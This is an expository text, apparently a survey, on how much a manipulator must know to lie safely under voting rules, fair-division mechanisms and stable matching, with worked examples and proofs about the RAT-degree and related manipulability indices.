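Many lies under the Borda count remain risky even for a voter who knows far more than half of the ballots. Klamler (2014), in *How risky is it to manipulate a scoring rule under incomplete information?*, shows that even the slightest uncertainty about the other ballots can make a manipulation backfire. The risk also depends on which ballots the voter knows. In the three-voter Borda election in the first section, voter 1 could lie safely when the one ballot she knew was a, b, c. If that ballot is c, a, b instead, the same lie can change the winner from her second choice to either her favourite or her last choice, depending on the ballot she doesn't know.

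## How high a non-dictatorial voting rule can score

None of the voting rules in the previous section has a degree much above half the number of voters. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not explain this, because for onto, non-dictatorial rules with three or more alternatives it excludes only degree n, which is equivalent to strategyproofness. It cannot give a tighter bound, since some of these rules have degree n − 1.

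### Adding up the ballots

Yoshimura gives an example with three candidates, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each voter names one candidate. If everyone names the same candidate, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the winner is the candidate whose number equals the remainder when the sum of the numbers on the ballots is divided by three. The rule is anonymous, because the order of addition doesn't matter, and it is unanimous by construction.

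Suppose there are five voters. Voter 1's favourite is 0, and she knows that three of the others will name 1, 1 and 2.

| The last voter names | Total of the other four ballots | Winner if voter 1 names 0 | Winner if she names 1 | Winner if she names 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each lie elects her favourite in one row where an honest ballot would not. But in the bottom row the others' total is a multiple of three, so the candidate she names wins, and lying makes her favourite lose. If she doesn't know even one of the other ballots, that ballot could make the others' total a multiple of three. She therefore has no safe manipulation until she knows every other ballot, so the degree is at least n − 1. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out n, so the degree is exactly n − 1.

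Hartman and colleagues describe another rule with this degree, which uses the ballots to pick one voter and then elects her first choice. The selection formula is so sensitive that any lie might stop the liar from being picked, unless she knows all the other ballots. The next section describes a selection of this kind for dividing goods. They only sketch the voting version, and their argument requires that one unknown ballot can still get any of the other voters picked. With three candidates there are only six possible rankings, so the argument works for at most seven voters unless the ballots contain more than a ranking. The modulo-3 rule has no such limit because it picks one of three candidates rather than one of n voters.

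### Is this a flaw in the measure?

The modulo-3 rule is undesirable in practice because it can elect a candidate whom few or no voters named. If four voters name 0 and one names 1, candidate 1 wins. If three name 0 and two name 1, the total is 2, so candidate 2 wins although nobody named that candidate.

In the measure's defense, strategyproofness has the same limitation. Dictatorships and constant rules are strategyproof, but that is no reason to use them. Neither concept measures whether a rule picks good winners, so a designer has to require that separately.

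This defence answers the complaint that the winners are bad, but the modulo-3 rule also does badly on manipulation. A voter who knows all the other ballots can almost always elect her favourite, and in about two thirds of cases she has to lie to do it. Under plurality with a large electorate, an equally well-informed voter usually can't change the result. The modulo-3 manipulator needs to know only the remainder when the others' total is divided by three, which anyone who has counted the votes could tell her.

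The rule also gives voters who think in probabilities little reason to be honest. If such a voter thinks the three remainders are equally likely, each candidate has about a one-in-three chance whatever she reports. A slight hunch about the remainder can then make lying more attractive than telling the truth. The degree of n − 1 describes only voters who refuse every risk, and they avoid lying here because the rule makes the effect of every ballot unpredictable. A high degree is therefore more informative among rules that respond sensibly to votes.

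### Rules that never punish turning up

One test of a sensible voting rule is *participation*, which requires that no voter would have done better by staying at home. Failing it is called the *no-show paradox*. The modulo-3 rule fails because, for example, if three voters name 0 and a fourth names 1, candidate 1 wins, but if a fifth voter turns up to support candidate 1, the total rises to 2 and candidate 2 wins. The rule that uses the ballots to pick a dictator fails too, since a voter who turns up can change the dictator to someone with very different tastes.

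Hartman and colleagues leave open whether any non-dictatorial rule that satisfies participation has a degree above ⌈n/2⌉ + 1, their upper bound for positional rules. Positional rules satisfy participation because a new voter never gives more points to a candidate than to one she likes better, so her arrival cannot replace the winner with someone she likes less. The literal answer to the question is yes, because a majority vote between two pre-selected candidates is strategyproof, has no dictator and satisfies participation. The difficult case is onto rules with three or more candidates.

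Participation excludes many familiar rules. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams discovered the no-show paradox in STV, and Hervé Moulin later proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation if there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered the voter threshold to 12. They wrote Condorcet consistency and participation as a logical formula and used a computer program to test whether any rule could satisfy it. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, the program constructed a rule that satisfies both. So with at least four candidates and 12 voters, any rule that answers the open question must fail to elect a Condorcet winner at some profile.

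### A ceiling at half the voters

Yoshimura proves an upper bound for tops-only rules, which use only each voter's first choice. With n voters and at least three candidates, such a rule has degree at most ⌈n/2⌉ if it is anonymous, unanimous and *winner-monotonic*, meaning that the winner still wins if a voter switches her ballot to that candidate.

The modulo-3 rule is not bound by this limit because it is not winner-monotonic. If five voters name 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, the total is 4 and candidate 1 wins. If the last voter switches to candidate 1, the total falls to 3 and candidate 0 wins. With four or more voters, n − 1 is above the limit.

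To prove the theorem, write h for ⌈n/2⌉ and suppose that nobody who knows h other ballots has a safe manipulation.

*Any h ballots either settle the election or leave it completely open.* Suppose that some h ballots rule out p but leave at least two possible winners. The remaining ballots can still change the winner, so there is a remaining voter and some combination of the other unknown ballots for which a candidate y wins if she submits a certain ballot but not if she names p. Suppose she ranks p first and y second and is indifferent among all the other candidates. She considers naming y instead of p.

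She knows that p cannot win. If y would win with her honest ballot, y still wins when she names y instead, by winner monotonicity. If anyone else would win with her honest ballot, naming y elects either y, whom she prefers, or another candidate she likes equally little. Naming y therefore never hurts her. It helps in the combination just described, where someone else wins with her honest ballot but y wins with one of her possible ballots, and so also wins if she names y. She therefore has a safe manipulation, which contradicts the assumption.

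*If the election is completely open, the remaining voters can elect any candidate by agreeing.* Any candidate x wins for some combination of the remaining ballots, and x keeps winning as these voters switch their ballots to x one at a time.

*For all candidates except at most one, h votes guarantee victory.* If h voters name a, then a can still win, because the rule is unanimous. So either those votes guarantee a's victory, or the election is completely open. Suppose that h votes guarantee victory for neither a nor b. Then b wins when h voters name a and the rest name b, and a wins when h voters name b and the rest name a. If n is odd, switching one voter from a to b turns the first profile into the second, and b must still win. If n is even, the two profiles differ only in who cast which ballot, so b must win in the second as well. Both cases contradict a's victory in the second profile.

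With at least three candidates, two of them, a and b, are now each guaranteed to win with h votes. If n is even, and half the voters name a and the other half name b, both would have to win, which is a contradiction.

Suppose n is odd, say five, so h is 3. Two voters name a and one names b. The last two voters can still give either candidate three votes, so both can win and the election is completely open. A third candidate, c, therefore wins if the last two voters name c. If the supporter of b switches to c as well, c still wins, with three votes against two for a. Three votes must therefore guarantee victory for c too, since otherwise the two supporters of a could have elected a.

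Now exchange a and c in this argument. If two voters name c and one names b, the election is completely open, so a wins if the last two voters name a. But these are the same five ballots as before, two for a, one for b and two for c, and they elected c. Since the rule is anonymous, this is impossible. The same argument works for every odd number of voters from three upwards. ∎

With three candidates, the proof doesn't need a voter who is indifferent among all but her top two, because only one candidate is below y. With four or more, a voter with a strict ranking who names y instead of p might change the winner from her third choice to her fourth, and winner monotonicity does not prevent this. The proof therefore doesn't establish the ceiling for elections with four or more candidates in which every voter has a strict ranking.

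### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Without anonymity, a dictatorship satisfies the remaining conditions and has degree n. Without unanimity, a constant rule does the same. Without winner monotonicity, the modulo-3 rule reaches degree n − 1. Any winner-monotonic rule that is onto is also unanimous, because if x wins at some profile, x still wins after we switch every ballot to x.

A rule can give one voter nearly all the power and still have a low degree. Consider a rule that elects voter 1's choice unless all the other voters name the same candidate, who then wins. Voter 1 never gains by lying, because her ballot matters only when it decides the election. But voter 2 may need to know only two other ballots to manipulate. Suppose she ranks a, b, c and knows that voter 1 will name c and voter 3 will name b. The others can no longer agree on a, so an honest ballot leaves c the winner.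 If voter 2 names b instead, the others may agree on b, and otherwise c still wins.

Knowing two ballots is therefore enough for a safe manipulation, but knowing one is not. If voter 2 knows only that voter 1 will name c, the others may all name her favourite, and voting for b would then stop it from winning. If she knows only that voter 3 will name b, voter 1 may name her favourite, and her vote for b could make the others unanimous and defeat it. This rule has degree 2 for any number of voters, although it differs from a dictatorship only when everyone except voter 1 agrees.

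### Medians with fixed ballots

Yoshimura also finds the exact degree for two families of tops-only rules. One consists of generalisations of the median rule, for alternatives that lie on a line. The designer adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n real ones, and the median of all 2n − 1 ballots wins. These rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, but not when voters may hold any preferences. If ℓ of the fixed ballots are at the left end of the line and r are at the right end, the degree is

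1 + min(ℓ, r).

In one example, five voters choose a tax rate of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent, and the designer places four fixed ballots.

| Fixed ballots | Winning rate | RAT-degree |
|---|---|---|
| two at 10, two at 50 | the median of the five votes | 3 |
| one at 10, three at 50 | the second-highest vote | 2 |
| four at 50 | the highest vote | 1 |
| four at 30 | 30, unless all five vote for more or all five for less | 1 |

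The safe manipulations come from voters whose preferences have more than one peak. Suppose five voters set a tax rate by the ordinary median rule. One of them most wants a rate of 10, but thinks that if taxes must be higher, they should be high enough to pay for something useful, so she ranks the rates 10, 50, 40, 30, 20. She knows that three of the others will vote for 20, 20 and 50. The rate 10 cannot win, since it can get at most two votes. She prefers higher rates among the rest, and switching her vote from 10 to 50 never lowers the median, so the switch is safe. If the fifth voter also votes for 50, the switch changes the outcome from 20, her last choice, to 50, her second.

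If she knew only two of the other votes, the other two voters might both want a rate of 10. Her honest vote would then give 10 a majority, and she could lose that majority by lying. In general, ℓ + 1 votes for higher rates are enough to rule out the lowest rate, and r + 1 votes for lower rates are enough to rule out the highest. Fixed ballots in the middle of the line affect neither threshold, so moving them does not change the degree.

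### Quotas

The second family of rules chooses a set of objects, such as the projects that a council will fund. Each voter names the set she would like most, and each object has a quota. An object is in the winning set if the number of voters who include it reaches its quota. These rules are strategyproof when preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether a voter wants an object doesn't depend on which others the group chooses. For unrestricted preferences, the degree is the smallest value, over all the objects, of

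min(q, n − q + 1),

where q is the object's quota. This is because q votes for an object guarantee that it is chosen, and n − q + 1 votes against it guarantee that it is not.

Suppose that five councillors vote on a swimming pool and a block of changing rooms, and each project needs three votes. The formula gives a degree of 3. One councillor would rather build nothing, but she prefers both projects to a pool without changing rooms. If she knows that three colleagues will vote for the pool, she knows that it will be built and can safely vote for the changing rooms. Doing so helps her if exactly two others vote for them.

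If the pool instead needs four votes, the degree falls to 2. Suppose a councillor most wants both projects but prefers neither to the changing rooms alone. She only needs to know that two colleagues oppose the pool. The pool then cannot get four votes, so she can safely vote against the changing rooms. If the pool needs all five votes, one known opponent is enough and the degree is 1. The degree depends on the object whose outcome can be settled by the fewest votes, so a single high quota lowers it for the whole rule, even if every other object needs a simple majority.

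With an odd number of voters, the ordinary median is the only rule in its family that reaches the upper bound of (n + 1)/2, and a simple majority on each object is the only quota rule that does. With an even number, several rules in each family share the highest degree, n/2. With four voters, for example, the designer can achieve a degree of 2 by putting one fixed ballot at each end of the line and the third anywhere.

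### The majority criterion

Plurality with a fixed tie-break, the ordinary median rule and simple majorities on each object all reach the ceiling when n is odd. All three also satisfy the *majority criterion*, which means that an alternative always wins if more than half the voters name it. Yoshimura proves that any tops-only rule that satisfies this criterion has degree exactly ⌈n/2⌉ if it is also anonymous and winner-monotonic. The previous section's argument for plurality relies only on anonymity and on a majority's power to elect its candidate, so it also shows that the degree of any such rule is no lower than ⌈n/2⌉.

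Yoshimura sees this as a strategic reason to adopt the majority criterion. But a rule can reach the ceiling without meeting that criterion, and such a rule can override a majority. In one of his examples, three voters choose among a, b and c. Candidate b wins if anyone votes for b. Otherwise, a wins with at least two votes, and c wins if a has fewer. One voter can therefore impose b on two who both prefer a.

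The degree is still 2, the highest possible for three voters under the theorem. If a voter knows that someone else will name b, no lie can help her because the result is already settled. If the one ballot she knows is for a or c, the third voter may name the other of these two. Whichever candidate she names then wins, so every lie can hurt her. A rule can therefore satisfy all three of Yoshimura's conditions and reach the highest possible degree while still letting one voter overrule a majority. A designer who cares about majorities has to require the majority criterion separately.

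### Adding a small chance of random dictatorship

All these limits apply to deterministic rules. Hartman and colleagues point out that a rule that uses chance can remove every safe manipulation. One such rule has a small probability of drawing a ballot at random and electing its first choice, and otherwise holds a plurality election. Even a voter who knows every other ballot risks a worse result by naming anyone but her favourite, because her own ballot may be drawn. They note that governments sometimes use chance to encourage honest tax reports, but think it very unlikely that people would accept it in an important election.

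Suppose there are 100 voters, and the rule draws one ballot at random with probability 1 per cent and otherwise uses plurality. A voter values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. She knows all the other ballots, and under plurality c wins if she names a, while b wins if she names b. Lying gains her 0.9 with probability 99 per cent, and she loses 0.1 if the rule draws her ballot, which happens once in 10,000 elections. Lying therefore gains her about 0.89 on average, but a voter who refuses any risk of loss still votes honestly.

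This reasoning treats the draw as a risk like any other. But the voter knows the draw's probabilities, so she may weigh them, as Hartman and colleagues allow for lotteries. If she does, the lie in this example is a safe manipulation, because she knows every other ballot and the lie raises her expected value. The degree then falls from n to n − 1, compared with about n/2 for plurality alone.

The score is so high because a lie now hurts the voter slightly whenever it fails to change the plurality winner. To lie safely, she must be certain that her ballot will be decisive, and she can't be certain if even one other ballot is unknown to her. Suppose she considers naming b instead of her favourite, a, and doesn't know the last voter's ballot. For the lie to help when the last voter names b, some other candidate y must win if she is honest. But the last voter may name y instead. Then her lie only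 replaces the vote that b lost from the last voter, while y has one more vote than before. So b still loses to y, and the lie only hurts her. This holds for any chance of a random draw strictly between 0 and 1, however small.

The designer cannot replace plurality in this mixture with a rule that uses more than first choices, although Hartman and colleagues suggest that any other desirable rule would work. Under the Borda count, a voter can have a safe manipulation that swaps the last two candidates in her ranking. If the mixture draws her ballot, it elects her first choice, which the swap does not affect, so the lie remains safe. To deter it, the mixture could draw two candidates as well as a ballot and elect whichever of the two that ballot ranks higher. Every lie reverses at least one pair, so every lie could then hurt the voter who tells it. However, the mixture would also have a small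 chance of electing a candidate whom everyone dislikes.

Neither mixture is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense for rules that use chance, since a lie can raise a voter's expected utility. By his theorem, a designer must always use random dictatorship to remove that incentive and never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below another. The restriction is weaker if every profile has a Condorcet winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) shows that, with an odd number of voters, a strategyproof rule can then also elect the Condorcet winner, or mix this with dictatorships. The result requires every candidate to be able to win. On larger sets of profiles that are sufficiently connected, the only strategyproof rules that meet this condition are random dictatorships.

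In *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, Mennle and Seuken (2015) calculate how much partial use of random dictatorship achieves. They measure the largest expected gain from a lie, on a scale where a voter's last choice is worth 0 and her first choice 1. For plurality with three voters, three candidates and random tie-breaking, this gain is one third. A voter can come close to it when all three voters have different favourites and she values her second choice almost as much as her first. If she votes honestly, each candidate has an equal chance of winning, but if she votes for her second choice, that candidate is certain to win.

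If the rule uses random dictatorship with probability p, the largest gain falls to (1 − p)/3, so a 1 per cent chance of random dictatorship reduces the gain by only 1 per cent. Mennle and Seuken prove that, with three voters and three candidates, no other rule achieves a better compromise between limiting this gain and electing the candidate with the most first choices. Their calculations for up to 18 voters suggest that both goals may be nearly achievable with larger electorates. With three voters, if the voter values her second choice at 0.9, her lie still benefits her on average unless random dictatorship decides at least eight elections in nine.

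## Fair division and matching

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when a group divides property, because each person usually cares only about her own share, which rules out many rankings of the outcomes. For example, letting people choose one good each in a fixed order is strategyproof, and nobody dictates the whole division.

Other impossibility theorems take the place of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem here, and two matter most. The first is that no deterministic, strategyproof way of cutting a cake is *proportional*, meaning that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the cake by her own valuation. The second concerns matchings, which pair people from two groups, such as students and tutors. A matching is *stable* if no student and tutor would both prefer each other to their assigned partners, and no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is strategyproof for everyone.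 A proportional or stable mechanism therefore has degree at most n − 1.

### Goods that cannot be split

Suppose n people report how much they value each of several goods, and a person's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. The *utilitarian* mechanism gives each good to whoever reports the highest value for it. Since nobody pays, a person can exaggerate all her values. This may win her more goods and never loses her any, so the degree is 0.

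The *normalized* version rescales each report so that its values add up to the same total, say 100. Claiming more for one good then means claiming less for another. With three or more goods, a person who knows nothing about the others always runs a risk by lying, because she may lose a good whose value she understated and win nothing in return. Hartman and colleagues show that this raises the degree to exactly 1.

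Suppose she values goods a, b and c at 50, 30 and 20, and knows that someone else will report 60, 35 and 5. She cannot win a with an honest report, so she loses nothing by moving her points from a to the other goods and reporting 0, 60 and 40. If nobody else outbids her, she gets b as well as c. With only two people and two goods, even the normalized version has degree 0. Each person then gets exactly one good, apart from ties, so she should put all her points on the one she prefers.

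In *round-robin*, people take turns in a fixed order, and on each turn the mechanism gives the person the remaining good she reported as most valuable. With at most n goods, nobody has a second turn. Each person therefore wants the best good left when her only turn comes, so the mechanism is strategyproof and has degree n.

One extra good lowers the degree to 1. Suppose the person who picks first values a and b at 10 each and everything else at 0, and the mechanism breaks her tie in favour of a. She knows that the second person wants b most and a least. If she is honest, she gets a, the second person takes b, and she ends up with 10. If she claims to prefer b, she gets b and may also get a on her second turn, so she ends up with at least 10 and perhaps 20. Hartman and colleagues give the exact degree as 1 for n + 1 to 2n goods. The same lie works with more goods, so the degree is at most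 1 whenever there are more goods than people.

This lie is safe only because she values a and b equally. If a were worth slightly more to her than b, a third person might take a, and she would have given up the better good without gaining anything in return. With three people, four goods and no ties, a person has no safe manipulation until she knows both of the other reports, so the degree would be 2. So round-robin is harder for most people to manipulate safely than its degree suggests.

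### One unknown report can reverse the outcome

Round-robin is nevertheless popular because it is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1), which means that if one person prefers another's bundle to her own, removing some single good from that bundle ends her envy. Hartman and colleagues' talk slides credit Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues with proving in 2017 that no strategyproof mechanism is EF1 when there are more than five goods. The highest possible degree for an EF1 mechanism is then n − 1.

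Hartman and colleagues reach it with a *volatile* selection rule, which uses the reports to choose one person to favour and another to disfavour. It is so sensitive that any change to one report can reverse the choice, depending on any other single report. One such rule works as follows, assuming that people may report numbers of any size:

1. Find the largest number in anyone's report.
2. Read its binary digits as a coded instruction. The code names a person, a good, a digit position and two possible selections.
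3. Look up the digit in that position in the named person's value for the named good.
4. Use the first selection if the digit is 0 and the second if it is 1.

The mechanism then picks a division that is best for the favoured person among all EF1 divisions in which nobody envies the disfavoured person. Such divisions always exist. Round-robin produces one if the disfavoured person picks last, because everyone else chooses before her in every round.

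Suppose person 1 values goods a, b and c at 6, 3 and 2. She knows that person 2 will report 2, 5 and 1, but she knows nothing about person 3. She considers reporting 2 instead of 3 for b. In binary, 3 is 11 and 2 is 10, so only the last digit changes. Person 3 might report an enormous number for a and 0 for the other goods, and the digits of that number might encode a rule that favours person 3 over person 1 if the last binary digit of person 1's reported value for b is 0, and person 1 over person 3 if it is 1.

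| Person 1's report for b | Favoured | Disfavoured | What person 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | person 1 | person 3 | a and c, worth 8 |
| 2 (lie) | person 3 | person 1 | c, worth 2 |

In the first row, person 3 gets nothing and envies person 1, but removing *a* from person 1's bundle ends the envy. In the second row, person 3 gets *a*. Person 1 cannot have *b* either, because person 2 would envy her.

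Every lie changes at least one digit of a reported number. As long as person 1 is missing one report, she cannot rule out that it contains the largest number and an instruction to read that digit. Someone who knows every report can often exploit the rule easily, by reporting a larger number than anyone else along with an instruction that favours herself. The high degree therefore comes from unpredictability, as it did for the voting rule that adds up the ballots.

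It also takes far more computation than round-robin. Finding the favoured person's best bundle is NP-hard even for two people. It resembles the knapsack problem of packing as much value as possible within a weight limit, with the other people's envy as the limit.

### Why a proportional cake cutter cannot be strategyproof

Biaoshuai Tao proved the impossibility for cakes in 2022, settling a question that Yiling Chen and colleagues had raised. The impossibility holds even for two people who value every part of the cake. In the full version of the paper, Bu and colleagues show that it still holds when the mechanism can throw cake away.

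The proof assumes such a mechanism exists and applies it to six cases. The cake has four quarters, A, B, C and D, and ε is a tiny positive number. The table lists how much each person values a unit of cake in each quarter.

| Case | Person 1's values for A, B, C, D | Person 2's values for A, B, C, D | What person 1 must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A and B |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and B |
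| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and C |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and C |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and B |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | impossible |

*Case 1.* Each person must get half of the cake by length. Call person 1's half A and B, and person 2's half C and D.

*Case 2.* Person 2 can get at most half of the length, because otherwise person 1 would get too little. Person 2 could get C and D by reporting as in case 1, so a strategyproof mechanism must give him both.

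In case 3, person 1 cannot get more than half of the length, because in case 2 she would then gain by reporting her case 3 values. If she got less than half of C and D together, she would need more of A and B to reach her fair share than that limit allows. If she got more than half of C and D, person 2 would need so much of the left side to compensate that person 1 would fall short of her fair share. So each person gets half of each side. We call person 1's pieces A and C.

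*Case 4.* Person 1 still cannot get more than half of the length. If she reported as in case 3, she would get A and C, the two quarters she values most, so she must get them here too. Person 2 gets B and D.

*Case 5.* As in case 2, person 2 could secure C and D with a lie, and he can get no more than half of the length. He must therefore get C and D.

*Case 6.* Person 2 cannot get much more than half of C and D, or he would have reported these values in case 4. To reach his fair share, he therefore needs about half of A. But person 1 could report as in case 5 and get all of A, so a strategyproof mechanism must give her almost all of it. It cannot do both. ∎

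Bu and colleagues extend the argument to mechanisms that guarantee each person only about 97.4 per cent of her proportional share. They leave open whether a strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a smaller fraction.

Restricting preferences helps, as it does in voting. Suppose everyone values the cake more toward the right. People take turns, and each divides the remaining cake at every point where her valuation changes. If k people are still waiting, including her, she takes the leftmost 1/k of each piece. If she is honest, she gets exactly 1/k of the remaining cake's value to her. If she hides a change, she gets the left end of a longer piece, which is the part she values least. This mechanism is proportional and strategyproof, so it has degree n. But Bu and colleagues prove that even with such preferences, no strategyproof mechanism can be Pareto optimal and also guarantee everyone some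 fixed positive fraction of a proportional share.

### From 0 to n − 1 by changing the order

For unrestricted valuations, small changes in procedure can move a proportional mechanism from one end of the scale almost to the other.

| Cake-cutting mechanism | RAT-degree |
|---|---|
| Equal division of every piece, fixed order | 0 |
| Moving knife | 0 |
| Moving-knife variants that are risk-avoiding truthful | 1 |
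| Equal division of every piece, rotating order | n − 1 |
| Hartman and colleagues' proportional, Pareto optimal mechanism | n − 1 |

Equal division cuts the cake wherever anyone's reported valuation changes, so that each person's reported valuation is constant within each piece. It then splits every piece into n equal parts, one for each person. In the fixed-order version, person 1 always gets the leftmost part of each piece.

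Two people divide a cake 100 cm long. Person 1 values the left half at 2 per centimetre and the right half at 1, a total of 150. If she is honest, she gets 75. If she and person 2 both claim to value the whole cake evenly, there is only one piece, and she gets its left half, which is worth 100 to her. She can tell this lie safely without any information, because the left end of a piece is always worth at least as much to her as the rest, so she never gets less than 75.

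In the rotating version, she gets the left part of the first piece, the right part of the second, and so on. If person 2's valuation changes at 40 cm, the same lie gives her the first 20 cm and the last 30 cm, which are worth only 70. With more people, a single unknown report can still add enough cuts to put her at the wrong end of the piece in which she hid a change. She can rule this out only if a report she knows has a change at the same point, but then hiding hers gains her nothing. The degree is therefore n − 1.

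This mechanism needs no elaborate decoding, but it is wasteful. If one person wants only the left half of the cake and another only the right half, it gives each of them half of what she wants and half of what she doesn't. Hartman and colleagues' other mechanism with degree n − 1 avoids this waste because it is Pareto optimal as well as proportional, and it also runs in polynomial time. Favouring one person is easier with a cake than with whole goods, because the mechanism can cut anywhere. Finding her best share while protecting everyone else's is then a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

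Both mechanisms may give a person many scattered slices, which is awkward if the cake stands for land or meeting time. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (2017) shows that if each piece must be connected, no deterministic, strategyproof mechanism can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of a proportional share.

The classic *moving-knife* procedure gives connected pieces. Each of the n people marks the point where the cake to its left is worth 1/n of the whole to her, and whoever has the leftmost mark takes the piece to the left of it. The others repeat this, measuring from the cut, until one person is left, who gets what remains.

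Bu and colleagues show that this procedure is not even risk-avoiding truthful. Suppose three people share a 90 cm cake, and one of them values every centimetre equally. She can claim that the first 15 cm are worth 1.5 per centimetre, the next 15 cm 0.5 and the rest 1. If someone else takes the first 10 cm and she goes next, she gets 35 cm instead of 30. Under her false report, no stretch shorter than 30 cm is worth a third of the cake, so lying never leaves her with less than a fair share. If she would have gone last after reporting truthfully, she still goes last and gets the same piece.

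In a variant by Bu and colleagues, each person marks all n − 1 cuts at the start, dividing the whole cake into n pieces that she values equally. The person with the leftmost first mark takes the cake up to that mark. Of the others, the person with the leftmost second mark takes the next piece, and so on. If everyone places some value on every part of the cake, any lie that moves a mark can leave a person with less than her fair share, so the degree is at least 1.

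It is no higher, because a lie can be safe for someone who knows that one rival's marks come later than her own. In the 90 cm example, person 1's honest marks are at 30 and 60 cm. She knows that person 2's are at 40 and 80, so person 2 cannot get a piece before her. If she has no piece by the second cut, person 3 must have taken the first, and her only remaining rival is person 2. She can therefore move her second mark from 60 to 79. If person 3 took the first 20 cm, she gets 59 cm instead of 40. If she takes the first piece herself, her second mark doesn't matter.

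Hartman and colleagues leave open the degrees of the Even–Paz algorithm, which repeatedly splits both the people and the cake in two, and of *maximum Nash welfare*, which chooses the division with the highest product of everyone's values. Later work on Nash welfare has concentrated on how much manipulators gain. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves that when a group divides a budget this way, no coalition can lie so that every member more than doubles her utility. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) studies the factor by which colluding people can gain when they share divisible goods. Neither result determines how many reports a manipulator would have to know.

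### Stable matching

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides. Two students and two tutors are enough to show it.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | tutor A | tutor B |
| Student 2 | tutor B | tutor A |
| Tutor A | student 2 | student 1 |
| Tutor B | student 1 | student 2 |

There are two stable matchings. One gives both students their first choice, and the other does this for both tutors. Suppose the mechanism picks the students' favourite. Tutor A can then *truncate* her list, claiming that she would rather have nobody than student 1. The only stable matching under the new reports is the tutors' favourite, so she gets student 2. If the mechanism instead picks the tutors' favourite, student 1 can gain by claiming that he would accept only tutor A. ∎

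*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, always finds the students' favourite stable matching. Each student proposes to his first choice. Each tutor provisionally keeps the student she likes best among those who have proposed to her and rejects the others, who propose to their next choices. This continues until there are no new proposals. Students cannot gain by lying about their preferences, although tutors can.

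Suppose the same four people are in a market with hundreds of others, all of whom they rank lower, and tutor A knows the reports of student 1, student 2 and tutor B. If she is honest, she is certain to get student 1. If she claims to accept only student 2, she rejects student 1, who proposes to tutor B. Tutor B prefers him and releases student 2, who proposes to tutor A. Nobody else can interrupt this chain, so the lie is certain to work, and the degree is at most 3. It is at least 1, because a tutor who rejects students without any information may end up with someone worse or with nobody. Hartman and colleagues do not narrow the range further.

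If tutors must rank everyone, tutor A can reject student 1 only when someone she claims to prefer has also proposed to her. Suppose she also knows that student 3 will propose to her first. She can rank student 2 first, student 3 second and student 1 third, which starts the same chain. She now needs to know four reports, which is within Hartman and colleagues' upper bound of 5 for this case.

The *Boston mechanism*, once used for school admissions in Boston, makes acceptances final in every round. A student who wastes her first application may find that her second choice is already full. Suppose each school has one place, and a student prefers school A to B and B to C. She knows that another student will put A first and that A prefers him to her. She therefore knows two reports, his and the school's, since schools are participants too. She can safely move A to the bottom of her list, because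 she has no chance there and will now apply to every other school one round earlier. This helps her if B prefers her to the student who would otherwise take its place in the first round. The degree is therefore at most 2. If the schools' priorities are public, she only needs to learn the other student's report.

In a market with 10,000 participants, degrees of 2 or 3 look very low compared with the degree of a plurality election of that size, which is 5,000. They mean that a manipulator needs to know the reports of only a few particular people. The manipulator may well know these people already, such as a colleague in the same department and two students who have visited both of them. But Tutor A could lie safely because the four people's preferences formed a cycle, and most tutors in a large market may not belong to such a cycle. Those tutors may have nothing to gain from lying, even if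 they know every report.

Another stable mechanism may do better. Hartman and colleagues leave open how high a stable mechanism's degree can be, and whether it can grow with the size of the market, as the degrees of the best fair-division mechanisms do.

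## How often manipulation is possible and how much it gains

The RAT-degree of a matching mechanism does not depend on how many participants, like tutor A, could ever gain by lying. Other measures count the situations in which a lie works or quantify the liar's gain. They are usually defined for a liar who knows all the other reports.

### Counting manipulable profiles

The *Nitzan–Kelly index* is the share of profiles at which at least one voter can get a better outcome by lying. With m candidates and n voters there are (m!)ⁿ profiles, so if d of them are manipulable, the index is d/(m!)ⁿ.

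Suppose three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. There are 216 profiles. If two voters share a favourite, it wins and the third voter cannot prevent this. A lie can therefore help only at the 48 profiles where all three favourites differ and a wins the tie. The supporter of b can then elect c by voting for it, and she gains if she ranks a last. Likewise, the supporter of c can elect b and gains if she ranks a last. At least one of them ranks a last at 36 of the 48 profiles, so the index is 36/216, or one sixth.

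This index does not depend on how many lies work or how good they are for the liar. In 1999, Aleskerov and Kurbanov computed it for 26 rules together with three further indices, whose formulas appear in a later paper by Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, *Computing the Degree of Manipulability in the Case of Multiple Choice*:

- I₁ is the share of a voter's m! − 1 possible lies that help her, averaged over all voters and profiles.
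- I₂ is the number of places by which the outcome rises in her ranking, averaged over the lies that help her and then over all voters and profiles. It counts as zero where no lie helps.
- I₃ is the same as I₂, except that it uses her best lie instead of the average one.

In the plurality example, there are 648 combinations of a voter and a profile, and the voter has a helpful lie in 48 of them. In each of those 48, two of her five possible lies help, and both change the winner from her last choice to her second. So I₁ is about 0.03, and I₂ and I₃ are both about 0.07.

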